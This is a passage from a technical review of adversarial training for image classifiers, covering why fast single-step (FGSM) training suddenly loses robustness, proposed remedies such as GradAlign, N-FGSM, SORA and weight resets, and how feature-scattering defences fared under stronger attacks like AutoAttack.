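Wong and colleagues' explanation, that FGSM perturbations are not varied enough, did not survive Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test with PGD perturbations restricted to the same extreme values. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that the network's loss stops being close to linear around each image, as FGSM requires. They measured this with gradient alignment, the average of

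cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ),

where η is random noise within the budget. A value of 1 means that the noise leaves the gradient's direction unchanged.

In their CIFAR-10 run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, at the same time as PGD accuracy collapsed. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%, so the single step had been solving the inner problem well.

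A single step can fail when the loss peaks partway along the attack direction. For example, let the loss be 0.1 + 8t(1 − t), where t is the distance along that direction as a fraction of the budget. FGSM moves directly to t = 1, where the loss is 0.1, the same as at the original image. An attack that moves a quarter of the budget per step reaches a loss of 1.6 after one step and the peak of 2.1 after two, at t = 0.5. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* reports this shape in a collapsed network, whose loss was highest in the middle of the allowed region.

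Kim, Lee and Lee described the same effect in 2020 as a distorted decision boundary. They found that a collapsed network can resist a full-size perturbation but fail against a smaller one in the same direction, and *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reproduced this result. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also found that FGSM training created a new boundary along the attack direction and left clean images closer to a boundary. However, networks trained against a different single-step attack collapsed without forming such a boundary, so distortion along the attack direction describes how FGSM training fails but cannot be the general cause of collapse.

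An attack can reveal the change in the gradients even if it rarely succeeds. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) used an attack that averages several full-size perturbations, each based on a new gradient. The more the gradients differ in direction, the more these perturbations cancel and the smaller their average becomes. As an FGSM-trained network suddenly lost its robustness, the average perturbation shrank, even though a two-step version of the attack fooled the network only 16% of the time.

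### A collapse caused by one filter

To see what makes a network so nonlinear, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single convolutional layer of four filters, small pattern detectors that the network applies across the image. The network collapsed at a budget of 10/255. Afterwards, one filter's weights had grown much larger than those of the others, and it resembled a Laplace filter, which detects edges and strongly amplifies fine noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

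The mechanism is easiest to follow with a single filter. The network divides the image into patches, and a patch contributes to the gradient only if the filter's output there is positive. If every patch has equal weight, the alignment is

(patches active in both images) / √(active in the clean image × active in the noisy image).

Suppose an ordinary filter is active on 50 of 100 patches in the clean image and 50 in the noisy one, with 48 in common. The alignment is 48/√(50 × 50), or 0.96. A Laplace filter might be active on only two patches in the clean image. If it is active on 50 in the noisy image, including those two, the alignment is 2/√(2 × 50), or 0.2. A small amount of noise has changed most of the gradient.

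Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that a wide single-layer network with random initial weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, under simplifying assumptions about the images. The alignment of their 18-layer network started at about 0.85. This helps explain why FGSM training works at first and fails only after the weights have changed.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) found a similar noise-sensitive filter in an FGSM-trained network and interpreted local linearity more broadly, as a measure of how strongly random noise affects the network. The two interpretations are compatible. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse of their deep network to particular filters, so the four-filter result shows one way collapse can happen, which may not be the usual one.

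Their best causal evidence from deep networks is that penalizing low gradient alignment prevented collapse. Nonlinearity therefore seems necessary for collapse, at least under FGSM training. This does not explain why training makes the network nonlinear, or why the change is so fast.

Abnormal adversarial examples may explain why robustness disappears so quickly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) uses this term for training examples on which the attack has the opposite of its intended effect and fails to mislead the network. According to Lin, a slightly distorted decision boundary produces a few of these examples, and training on them distorts the boundary further, which produces more.

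Lin tested this with single-step training from a random start and a budget of 16/255, and the network collapsed in the ninth epoch. The abnormal examples were closely tied to the onset of collapse, and suppressing them prevented it. This fits well with the explanation that the network stops being locally linear, since a single step is most likely to lower the loss instead of raising it where the gradient changes direction. Lin's account also includes a feedback loop, which the other geometric explanations lack.

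### What the network learns instead

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a collapsed network comes to rely on features that predict the class well but that small perturbations can easily change. This is compatible with the geometric explanations, because such a network can classify clean images accurately while its output changes sharply near them.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compared collapse to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a weak trigger for the correct class, and that the network then learns one pathway that responds to the trigger and another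 that responds to the image. Their explanation resembles label leaking, with an added claim about how the network processes the leaked information.

Zhao and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. At epoch 5, before the collapse, perturbations for different classes had clearly different distributions. By epoch 20, after the collapse, the distributions overlapped and the measured distance between them was zero. The researchers concluded that the gradient now came mainly from the trigger pathway instead of the image's content.

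This result fits poorly with the backdoor comparison, because a trigger for the correct class should differ between classes. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that the trigger is only a weak part of each perturbation. To test this, they added a training term that pushed each perturbation away from the average for its class. Ordinary single-step training with a random start ended with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and zero under ten-step PGD. With the added term, the network did not collapse and had 21.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD. This supports the idea that patterns shared within a class contribute to the collapse, but the term could also have prevented it by making the perturbations more varied.

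*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a loss of features that help to identify more than one class, as wheels do for both cars and trucks. A measure of how much classes share features fell sharply after collapse, which suggests that the network had lost these features almost completely. But the measurements compare the network before and after collapse, so the loss may be a result of collapse rather than its cause.

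That study proposes the same mechanism for robust overfitting, the gradual decline seen in long multi-step training. Lin attributes ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting to a shared tendency to memorise particular training patterns. Andriushchenko and Flammarion regard robust and catastrophic overfitting as separate, because their alignment penalty prevented sudden collapse for up to 200 epochs but robustness still declined slightly in longer runs. The two views are compatible if both problems involve memorisation but only the sudden one requires a loss of local linearity.

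### Whether the damage is concentrated

Researchers disagree about how much of the network is responsible for collapse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, found that adversarial perturbations strongly changed only a few channels (the separate outputs of a layer's filters). Switching off those channels made a collapsed network more accurate on adversarial examples and only slightly less accurate on clean images. However, they generated these examples against the original network, and an attacker could make new ones for the altered version.

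They also caused a collapse deliberately. At a budget of 8/255, where training was normally stable, they trained the network to exaggerate the difference between clean and adversarial images in selected channels. Exaggerating it in the top 10% of channels at one point in the network produced a collapse. The top 1% was not enough, and with the top 20% the network failed to train at all. This is stronger evidence than switching channels off, but ordinary collapses may still start some other way.

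Pan's results suggest that the damage is more widespread. He took a collapsed network with 4.3% PGD accuracy, identified the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most, and restored their pre-collapse values. Accuracy rose to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network.

The restored weights may have worked badly with the unrestored ones, since restoring a random selection of the same size reduced accuracy to 1.0%. Changes to weights throughout the network could also act through a few channels, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Both come mainly from 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, and neither shows how concentrated the damage is in other architectures.

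### Whether training pushes the network towards collapse

Tramèr and colleagues had argued that a network can lower its training loss by weakening the attack rather than by becoming robust. If so, training pushes the network toward collapse. Pan proposes instead that the weights drift into collapse because the training loss hardly changes along the way.

He tested this by moving in a straight line from the running average of the weights, w̄, to the current weights, w:

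w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α going from 0 to 1.

Pan recalculated the training attack at each point and repeated the test for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level on every path. On the paths to collapsed weights, the network lost 69% to 77% of its PGD accuracy, and the training loss was no better at the collapsed end. Pan concluded that training does almost nothing to bring the weights back.

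A 7.5% variation in the loss is larger than it looks because Pan's training procedure used label smoothing of 0.4, which keeps the loss from approaching zero. With ten classes, the lowest possible loss is about 1.5, and giving every class the same probability produces a loss of 2.3. If the usual loss was around 2, a 7.5% change would be 0.15, nearly a fifth of that range. The starting point could also hide a benefit from collapse, since averaged weights often have a lower loss than the current ones.

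Pan's theoretical argument is weaker than his measurements. He assumes that the drift has no preferred direction and fluctuates around a stable level, but also that its size grows with the number of updates. These assumptions contradict each other, and if the drift does keep growing, its average grows too. Pan also acknowledges that plain FGSM training has a persistent bias that eventually shifts the averaged weights too. He measured plain FGSM in the most detail, so random drift cannot fully explain the collapse he recorded.

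Tramèr and colleagues' account therefore remains more convincing for plain FGSM, especially because FGSM accuracy roughly doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run. Both accounts could also apply together, because if moving towards collapse barely raises the training loss, even a small benefit from weakening the attack might be enough to cause it. Pan's evidence comes from at most three random seeds, and some of his statistics from only two. He also found that adding measurements during training altered the random numbers and changed which runs collapsed.

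### Whether a collapsed network can be useful

Zhao and colleagues (2024) argued that collapse may not need to be fixed, because a collapsed network can be both accurate and robust if random noise is added to each test image. They reasoned that adversarial perturbations fool such a network through a few channels, and that noise disrupts the perturbation while leaving enough of the image to classify. Their collapsed network classified 89.8% of clean images correctly without noise and 89.6% with it. For an ordinary network, noise reduced clean accuracy from 94.4% to 80.6% and gave no protection against PGD.

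The table compares their collapsed networks with networks that they kept stable. All received uniform noise of up to 16/255 per pixel value at test time, and the attacks had a budget of 16/255. Figures are percentages.

| Training budget | Network | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | stable | 76.7 | 28.6 | 20.1 |
| 10/255 | collapsed | 88.9 | 38.6 | 19.5 |
| 12/255 | stable | 72.6 | 31.4 | 22.1 |
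| 12/255 | collapsed | 89.4 | 51.3 | 31.6 |
| 14/255 | stable | 69.0 | 32.6 | 23.5 |
| 14/255 | collapsed | 89.1 | 46.3 | 30.7 |
| 16/255 | stable | 64.1 | 36.8 | 27.4 |
| 16/255 | collapsed | 88.5 | 58.5 | 43.5 |

The best result would be remarkable if it held up, because at the same budget, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network trained against ten-step PGD reached only 30.7% under a 50-step PGD test. But the table contains signs that the attacks were too weak. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the collapsed networks by 15 to 20 points, compared with about nine points for the stable ones. At a training budget of 10/255, this entirely removed the collapsed networks' advantage in robustness.

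The main weakness is that the attacks were not designed for a network with random inputs. A gradient computed with one draw of the noise may be of little use for the next. An attacker who knows about the noise can average the gradient over many draws at each step and look for a perturbation that works on most of them. AutoAttack's standard version does not do this, and Zhao and colleagues' main results include no attack that does.

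They did test adversarial examples made for stable networks, which had little effect on a collapsed one. That result is relevant to attackers without access to the network, but adversarial training is meant to resist white-box attackers, who have that access. Without noise, the collapsed networks they trained with Wong and colleagues' method had zero accuracy under AutoAttack, so any protection depends on the noise continuing to confuse the attacker.

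## Whether the collapse of single-step training can be prevented

Most research on catastrophic overfitting is about preventing it rather than using the collapsed network. The remedies change the loss, the attack or the weights. They have to add little computation, because saving computation is the reason for training with a single step.

### Penalizing changes in the gradient

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned their measure of local linearity into a penalty called GradAlign. The training loss becomes

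L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ],

where δ is the single-step perturbation, η is random noise within the budget and λ is usually 0.2. At that weight, the fall in alignment during their network's collapse, from 0.95 to 0.05, would raise the penalty from 0.01 to 0.19, so training has a reason to keep the gradient steady.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GradAlign to train on CIFAR-10 at perturbation budgets up to 16/255 without a collapse, whereas a random start alone prevented collapse only up to about 9/255.

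The penalty slows training because it contains gradients, which the weight update has to differentiate again. In *FastAT Benchmark*, GradAlign took 94 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 32 for single-step training from a random start and 116 for PGD training. On Tiny-ImageNet it took 10 hours, two hours longer than PGD training. *SORA* objects that GradAlign steadies the gradient in random directions, most of which an attacker would never use, and that this may restrict the network more than necessary and lower its clean accuracy.

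ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, measures linearity without the second differentiation. It draws two random points near the image, picks a third point on the line between them, and penalizes the squared gap between the loss there and the value given by linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends. If those losses are 1.0 and 1.4, the interpolated value halfway is 1.2. With the recommended weight of 1,000, an actual loss of 1.21 adds a penalty of 1,000 × 0.01², or 0.1.

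ELLE needs only three more forward passes, but it did not prevent every failure. Over three CIFAR-10 runs in *FastAT Benchmark*, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. The average under 50-step PGD was 47.2%, so the failed run's model probably had masked gradients, which made it look far more robust under PGD than it was.

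### Adding more noise

De Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM in 2022. It doubles the range of the random start and leaves out the clipping that normally returns the perturbation to the budget:

x′ = x + η + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x + η)), with each ηᵢ drawn uniformly between −2ε and 2ε.

The only remaining limit is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. At a budget of 8/255, a value that starts 12 levels above the original and has a positive gradient ends 20 levels above it. Wong and colleagues' method would have clipped it to 8 levels above the original. About half of all values end outside the budget because their noise and gradient step have the same sign.

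If the noise in N-FGSM is independent of the gradient's sign, the root-mean-square change per value is ε · √(4/3 + 1), or about 1.53ε. For a budget of 8/255, that is about 12/255, compared with about 7/255 for Wong and colleagues' method. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had argued that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, but N-FGSM lengthens it and is more stable. *SORA* attributes the benefit to varying the perturbation size, since a network trained on perturbations of one size can learn to resist only that size.

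N-FGSM needs no additional passes and took about as long as ordinary training from a random start. De Jorge and colleagues reported stable training on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 16/255, the same range as GradAlign. But the limit depends on the data. In *SORA*, N-FGSM ended with 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of only 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue.

### Starting from earlier perturbations

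FGSM-PGI, which Jia and colleagues developed in 2022, replaces the random start with a perturbation saved from earlier in training. In its basic form, the rule for epoch t is

δₜ = clip( δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δₜ₋₁)) ).

FGSM-PGI saves a perturbation for each image and updates it with one step per epoch, so after ten epochs the perturbation has built up over ten steps. Free training instead passes its perturbations on to the next batch. The weights change a great deal between epochs, so the saved perturbation is partly out of date. FGSM-PGI also penalizes the squared difference between the network's outputs at the start and end of the step.

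The main drawback is memory use. One copy of the perturbations for Tiny-ImageNet's 100,000 training images takes 4.9 GB in 32-bit numbers. *FastAT Benchmark* measured peak memory use of 18.6 GB for FGSM-PGI on this dataset, compared with 4.6 GB for a random start. For the 1.28 million images of full ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, one copy would need about 770 GB. Lower precision or storage outside the GPU would ease the problem, and a later method, FGSM-UAP, avoids most of it by sharing a few perturbations among all images.

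### Keeping the outputs consistent

Sriramanan and colleagues' NuAT, from 2021, compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked images for a whole batch at once. Its loss is

L(f(x), y) + λ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖\*,

where f gives the logits. The differences form a table with one row per image and one column per class, and ‖·‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. These measure how much the table varies along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

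The nuclear norm depends on whether the differences point the same way as well as on their size. Suppose a batch has two images and the attack shifts the logits of both by (1, 0). The table of differences has one non-zero singular value, √2, so the norm is about 1.41. If the attack shifts one image by (1, 0) and the other by (0, 1), both singular values are 1 and the norm is 2, although each image has moved just as far. The penalty is therefore larger when the attack moves different images in different directions. This contradicts Pan's description of the effect as a penalty on concentrating the differences in a few directions.

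NuAT worked well on CIFAR-10 and badly on datasets with more classes. In *FastAT Benchmark*, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training without weight averaging reached 21.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, NuAT classified only 26.6% of clean images correctly.

The weight λ is probably responsible for much of this. If differences of a given total size spread evenly over r directions, the nuclear norm grows with √r, and r cannot exceed the number of classes. Moving from 10 classes to 100 can therefore make the same λ count about 3.2 (√10) times as much. Dividing the usual λ of 4 by √10 gives 1.26. Pan, who used the nuclear norm in a larger method, found by trial that 1.25 worked best on CIFAR-100. His network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 27.2% with that weight and 11.2% with a weight of 4. The close match may be partly luck, since real differences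 need not spread evenly.

LIET, from 2025, addresses label leaking by removing information about the label during training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, it used almost no more memory than a random start and took about 37% longer on CIFAR-10. Its results hardly varied between runs on any of the three datasets. The benchmark and LIET have two authors in common, so an independent test would be useful.

### Replacing the loss with an upper bound

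You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and change the loss that training minimizes. Cross-entropy curves upwards as a function of the logits, but its curvature is never more than ½. The loss on an attacked image therefore cannot exceed

L(f(x)) + dᵀ(p − y) + ¼‖d‖²,

where d = f(x + δ) − f(x) is the change in the logits, p is the vector of class probabilities for the clean image, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the loss on the clean image. The second estimates how much the attack raises it, and the third penalizes any change in the logits.

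For example, suppose a clean image has logits (2, 0), the first class is correct, and the attack changes the logits to (0, 1). The clean loss is 0.13, the second term is 0.36 and the third is 1.25, which gives a bound of 1.73. The loss on the attacked image is 1.31. Training on the bound penalizes the change more heavily than training on the loss. But the bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack found, so a network can still have a high loss at perturbations that a single step misses.

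You and Lee added the bound to existing methods on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the change, with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Clean, with bound | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, with bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, random start | 84.3 | 71.1 | 43.3 | 38.5 |
| N-FGSM | 81.2 | 80.8 | 45.2 | 47.0 |
| GradAlign | 82.9 | 79.8 | 45.8 | 47.3 |
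| FGSM-PGI | 81.5 | 80.5 | 48.4 | 48.4 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.5 | 80.2 | 48.3 | 49.9 |

The bound added between 7 and 19 minutes to training. It improved N-FGSM, GradAlign and PGD training by one to two points, but it worsened training from a random start, the method in this table that is most likely to collapse. You and Lee suggest that the random-start attack often produces misleading perturbations, and that the bound then smooths the loss in the wrong places. The bound is better understood as an addition to training that is already stable.

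A second version starts with the bound and gradually shifts to the ordinary loss during training. It usually preserved more clean accuracy than the first version but gained less robustness. With N-FGSM, for example, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.6%, compared with 47.0% for the first version.

### Adapting the step size

A single-step attack fails when it moves the image past the point where the loss is highest. *SORA* estimates where that point lies from two pixel gradients. The attack already computes the first. The weight update can supply the second, taken at the attacked image, by extending its backward pass one more layer to the input.

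Let s₀ be the slope of the loss along the attack direction at the start of the step, and s₁ the slope at the end. If the loss is quadratic, the slope changes at a constant rate, and it reaches zero at a step of

α\* = α / (1 − s₁/s₀).

If a step of 8/255 halves the slope of the loss, the loss peaks at 16/255 and the attack could have gone further. If the slope after the step is the same size but negative, the loss peaks at 4/255 and the attack went twice as far as it should have.

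SORA changes this formula for practical use. It replaces α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02 and the slope ratio with a running average v over recent batches. The largest step for the next batch is then

α\* = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) ),

or 2ε if v is 1 or more. At a budget of 8/255, an average ratio of 0.5 gives a largest step of about 10/255, and a ratio of zero gives 5/255. The attack starts from a random point and draws a separate step for each pixel value between zero and α\*. Like N-FGSM, it does not clip the result to the budget. The estimate always comes from earlier batches and slightly older weights, so it adds almost nothing to the training time.

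The cosine between the same two gradients, which the SORA researchers call PertAlign, also gives early warning of collapse. In one FGSM run it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. The similar measure that Pan tracked gave an earlier warning but required a PGD attack.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step for nearly all of training, so the adaptive rule rarely changed the step. The rule mattered more on PathMNIST, where the step kept changing. The table shows accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255 on PathMNIST and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. AAER, a method by Lin and colleagues, penalizes abnormal adversarial examples.

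| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5 | 0.4 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 74.9 | 1.9 | 49.4 | 15.5 |
| AAER | 81.4 | 1.9 | 48.3 | 17.2 |
| SORA | 84.9 | 35.5 | 57.3 | 18.6 |

Each method kept the same settings on every dataset. This disadvantages methods that need tuning, but a method that needs a search for every new dataset no longer saves much computation. The SORA researchers also searched for better settings for several competing methods, but found none that did well on PathMNIST without losing a lot of accuracy on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

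On PathMNIST, SORA had 45.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Removing the adaptive step lowered this to 17.2%, but removing the separate random step for each pixel lowered it only to 45.4%. The second result fits poorly with *SORA*'s emphasis on varied perturbations, at least for variation in the step size.

### Cost and variation between runs

*FastAT Benchmark* trained every method with three random seeds. The table gives the training time on CIFAR-10, the peak memory on Tiny-ImageNet, and the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy under AutoAttack.

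| Training | Minutes | Memory (GB) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Single step, random start | 32 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| N-FGSM | 32 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| LIET | 43 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| FGSM-PGI | 44 | 18.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| NuAT | 49 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| ELLE | 49 | 8.9 | 25.3 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| GradAlign | 94 | 6.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
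| PGD | 116 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A large spread between runs is a sign of collapse, but a small one does not rule it out. NuAT varied little on Tiny-ImageNet because it did badly in all three runs. Plain FGSM varied by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, although Pan found that it collapsed with all three seeds he tried under the same settings. The benchmark averages the weights and keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on validation images, so its final scores can come from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

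A method that is stable on one dataset may also be unstable on another. AAER had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, but further results that Pan lists from the benchmark show a standard deviation of 11.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet, with an average of 8.7%.

### Resetting the weights

Pan reverses the collapse after it begins by replacing the current weights with their running average, which fails later or not at all. After each epoch, he measures the network's accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, he resets the weights to the running average and continues training. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and there can be no more than five.

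Pan chose a threshold of 8 points because healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below their best in 600 epochs, while every collapse he observed began with a fall of at least 9.6. A higher threshold can trigger the reset too late. In two runs that were identical up to epoch 18, a threshold of 8 points triggered a reset in time, and the network finished with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 triggered it one epoch later, and the network finished with 7.9%. With a decay of 0.9995, one epoch of about 383 updates contributes 17% of the running average and two contribute 32%, so a short delay adds many collapsed weights to the average.

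The reset only works if the average remains robust, so Pan designed an accompanying training method, which combines the nuclear norm with a penalty on the squared difference between each image's clean and attacked logits. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest fast methods and about 2 for PGD training. The reset did not help plain FGSM training, whose average also deteriorates. FGSM training with resets reached 38.3%, about the same as the benchmark result without them.

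On CIFAR-10, four runs with the rule averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack and none collapsed. Without it, two of four runs collapsed and the average was 29.1%. The gap looks like the effect of the rule, but the individual runs give it less support:

- With seed 2, the unprotected network collapsed to 7.5%. The protected one needed several resets and reached 50.6%.
- With seed 1, the unprotected network collapsed to 7.6%. The protected one reached 50.4% without a single reset.
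- With seeds 0 and 3, neither version collapsed and the rule made no resets.

The rule changes nothing until it triggers a reset, so the protected run with seed 1 must have survived for another reason, such as a different sequence of random numbers. The rule probably would not have caught the unprotected collapse with that seed either. At the end of training, that network still had 59.2% accuracy on the validation images under ten steps of PGD, but 25.6% on test images under 50 steps. Pan thinks it had memorized the validation distribution. The two figures also come from attacks of different lengths, so gradient masking could explain part of the gap.

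Only one of the four seeds therefore shows a rescue. The comparison between thresholds is stronger evidence that the reset caused the rescue. So is another run, in which Pan reset the same seed at epoch 18 regardless of its accuracy and reached 50.0%. The rule never triggered in his main runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so those results come from the training method alone.

### What prevention can mean

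None of these methods comes with a proof that training cannot collapse. The claim that a method prevents collapse means that its developers saw none in a certain number of runs, with particular data, budgets and settings. If each run fails with probability q, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the runs leave plausible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

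When none of four runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence, a limit that Pan acknowledges. For the three runs per method in *FastAT Benchmark* the upper limit is 63%, and for ten runs it would be 26%. Showing that a method collapses less than 5% of the time would take 59 runs without a collapse. Comparisons between small groups are just as uncertain. If Pan's rule had no effect and two of his eight runs were going to collapse anyway, both would fall in the unprotected group 21% of the time.

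Measurements taken during training can be better evidence of stability than a count of failures. Pan, for example, argues that his four successful runs never came close to the threshold. Gradient alignment and PertAlign could be used in the same way for other methods. But the failure with seed 1 did not show up in validation accuracy or in Pan's comparison of attack directions, so normal measurements are not conclusive evidence of stability.

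For someone who needs one robust network, an occasional collapse mainly adds training time, because they can discard the failed network and train another. If each run fails with probability q, the expected number of runs is 1/(1 − q). At Pan's unprotected rate of one failure in two, getting a robust network from his 1.05-hour runs would take 2.1 hours on average, about as long as PGD training. At one failure in ten, it would take 1.2 hours and keep most of the speed advantage, as long as the final test can detect collapses that ten-step PGD misses.

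## How feature scattering fared against stronger attacks

Zhang and Wang's CIFAR-10 network kept 60.6% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, 100 steps of PGD on the margin loss. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the same released network, its accuracy fell to 36.6%, while the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.0%. Feature scattering had led PGD training by 15 points in Zhang and Wang's tests, but it trailed by more than seven under AutoAttack.

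### Results under AutoAttack

The table adds the networks from two related methods, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training. It also shows three of AutoAttack's components separately: APGD-CE (which uses cross-entropy), the gradient-free Square Attack, and targeted APGD-DLR. All figures are accuracy in per cent, at a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean | Reported | APGD-CE | Square Attack | Targeted APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
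|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.3 | 44.0 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 59.1 | 37.3 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3 | 68.7 | 71.4 | 66.9 | 37.5 | 36.5 |
| Bilateral, network 1 | 92.8 | 58.6 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 33.6 | 29.4 |
| Bilateral, network 2 | 92.8 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 29.7 | 26.9 |

Targeted APGD-DLR caused nearly all of the feature scattering network's drop in accuracy, and the other attacks lowered it by less than one further point. Under APGD-CE, the attack most like ordinary PGD, accuracy stayed above the reported figure. Croce and Hein also ran APGD-DLR without target classes, which helps to separate the effect of the loss from that of the targets. Accuracy under that version was 49.0%. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and targeting particular classes lowered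 it by another 12. The PGD-trained network's accuracy was between 44% and 46% under all three attacks, so the choice of loss hardly mattered for that network.

The robust accuracy of the related methods fell just as far. Adversarial interpolation had a higher reported score than feature scattering, but the two were level under AutoAttack. Of the bilateral networks, the one with the higher reported score did worse there. Feature scattering beat bilateral training by at least seven points under AutoAttack, though its clean accuracy was lower.

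Free training, single-step training from a random start and YOPO also did better than feature scattering, with scores between 41% and 45%. The single-step network had only 18 layers, while Zhang and Wang used a much wider network with 28.

### Later attacks on the same network

Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, attacked the network through its internal layers. They trained a small classifier on the output of each internal block, leaving the network itself unchanged. Their attack mixes the logits of one of these classifiers with the network's final logits and follows the gradient of the mixture. They reasoned that later layers cannot correct features corrupted in an early layer. The attack also tries several mixing weights, because the best one differs between defences.

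This attack reduced the accuracy of the feature scattering model to 36.0%, using at most 6,000 forward passes per image. A version with up to 100,000 passes reduced it to 35.9%. Ordinary PGD with 100 steps had left accuracy at 69.0%, so PGD was weak more because of the direction of its steps than because it took too few.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches for the best attack on each defence. It combines known attacks, loss functions and changes to the network, and picks a sequence of three attacks. On 10 of 24 defences, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 51 points more than AutoAttack did. It found no better attack on feature scattering, leaving accuracy at 37.1%, compared with 36.7% under AutoAttack in the same tests. A search limited to known techniques can't rule out a stronger attack, but this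 one had found large errors in AutoAttack's results for other defences.

### Imbalanced gradients

These results show that PGD overestimated the network's robustness. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) looked for the cause in the two terms of the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit (z_max) minus the correct-class logit (z_y). An attack can succeed by raising z_max or lowering z_y, and the gradient of the loss is the sum of the two terms' gradients. If these point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one, even when only the smaller one leads to an adversarial example. Cross-entropy also contains the term −z_y, so attacks that use it can fail in the same way.

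Ma and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that has one input, x, and two scores. The input starts at x = 0, class 1 is correct, and the attacker may move x anywhere between −2 and 2. The scores below are made up to keep the arithmetic easy, but they behave like theirs.

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class, z₁ | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong class, z₂ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
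| Margin loss, z₂ − z₁ | 1 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

At x = 0, moving right by one unit lowers the correct score z₁ by 2 and the wrong score z₂ by 1. The margin loss rises by 1, so a gradient attack moves right until it reaches the limit at x = 2. The loss there is still negative, so the classifier is still correct. The adversarial example is at x = −2. An attack that maximized only z₂ would move left and find it, even though the margin loss falls on the way.

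In this example, a random start would also work if it fell to the left of −1, which happens a quarter of the time. A random start is much less likely to help with an image, which has thousands of input values. When Ma and colleagues ran PGD against feature scattering with 100 random restarts of 400 steps each, accuracy fell only from 68.6% to 64.1%. Adding momentum, which makes each step partly repeat the previous ones, made the attack weaker.

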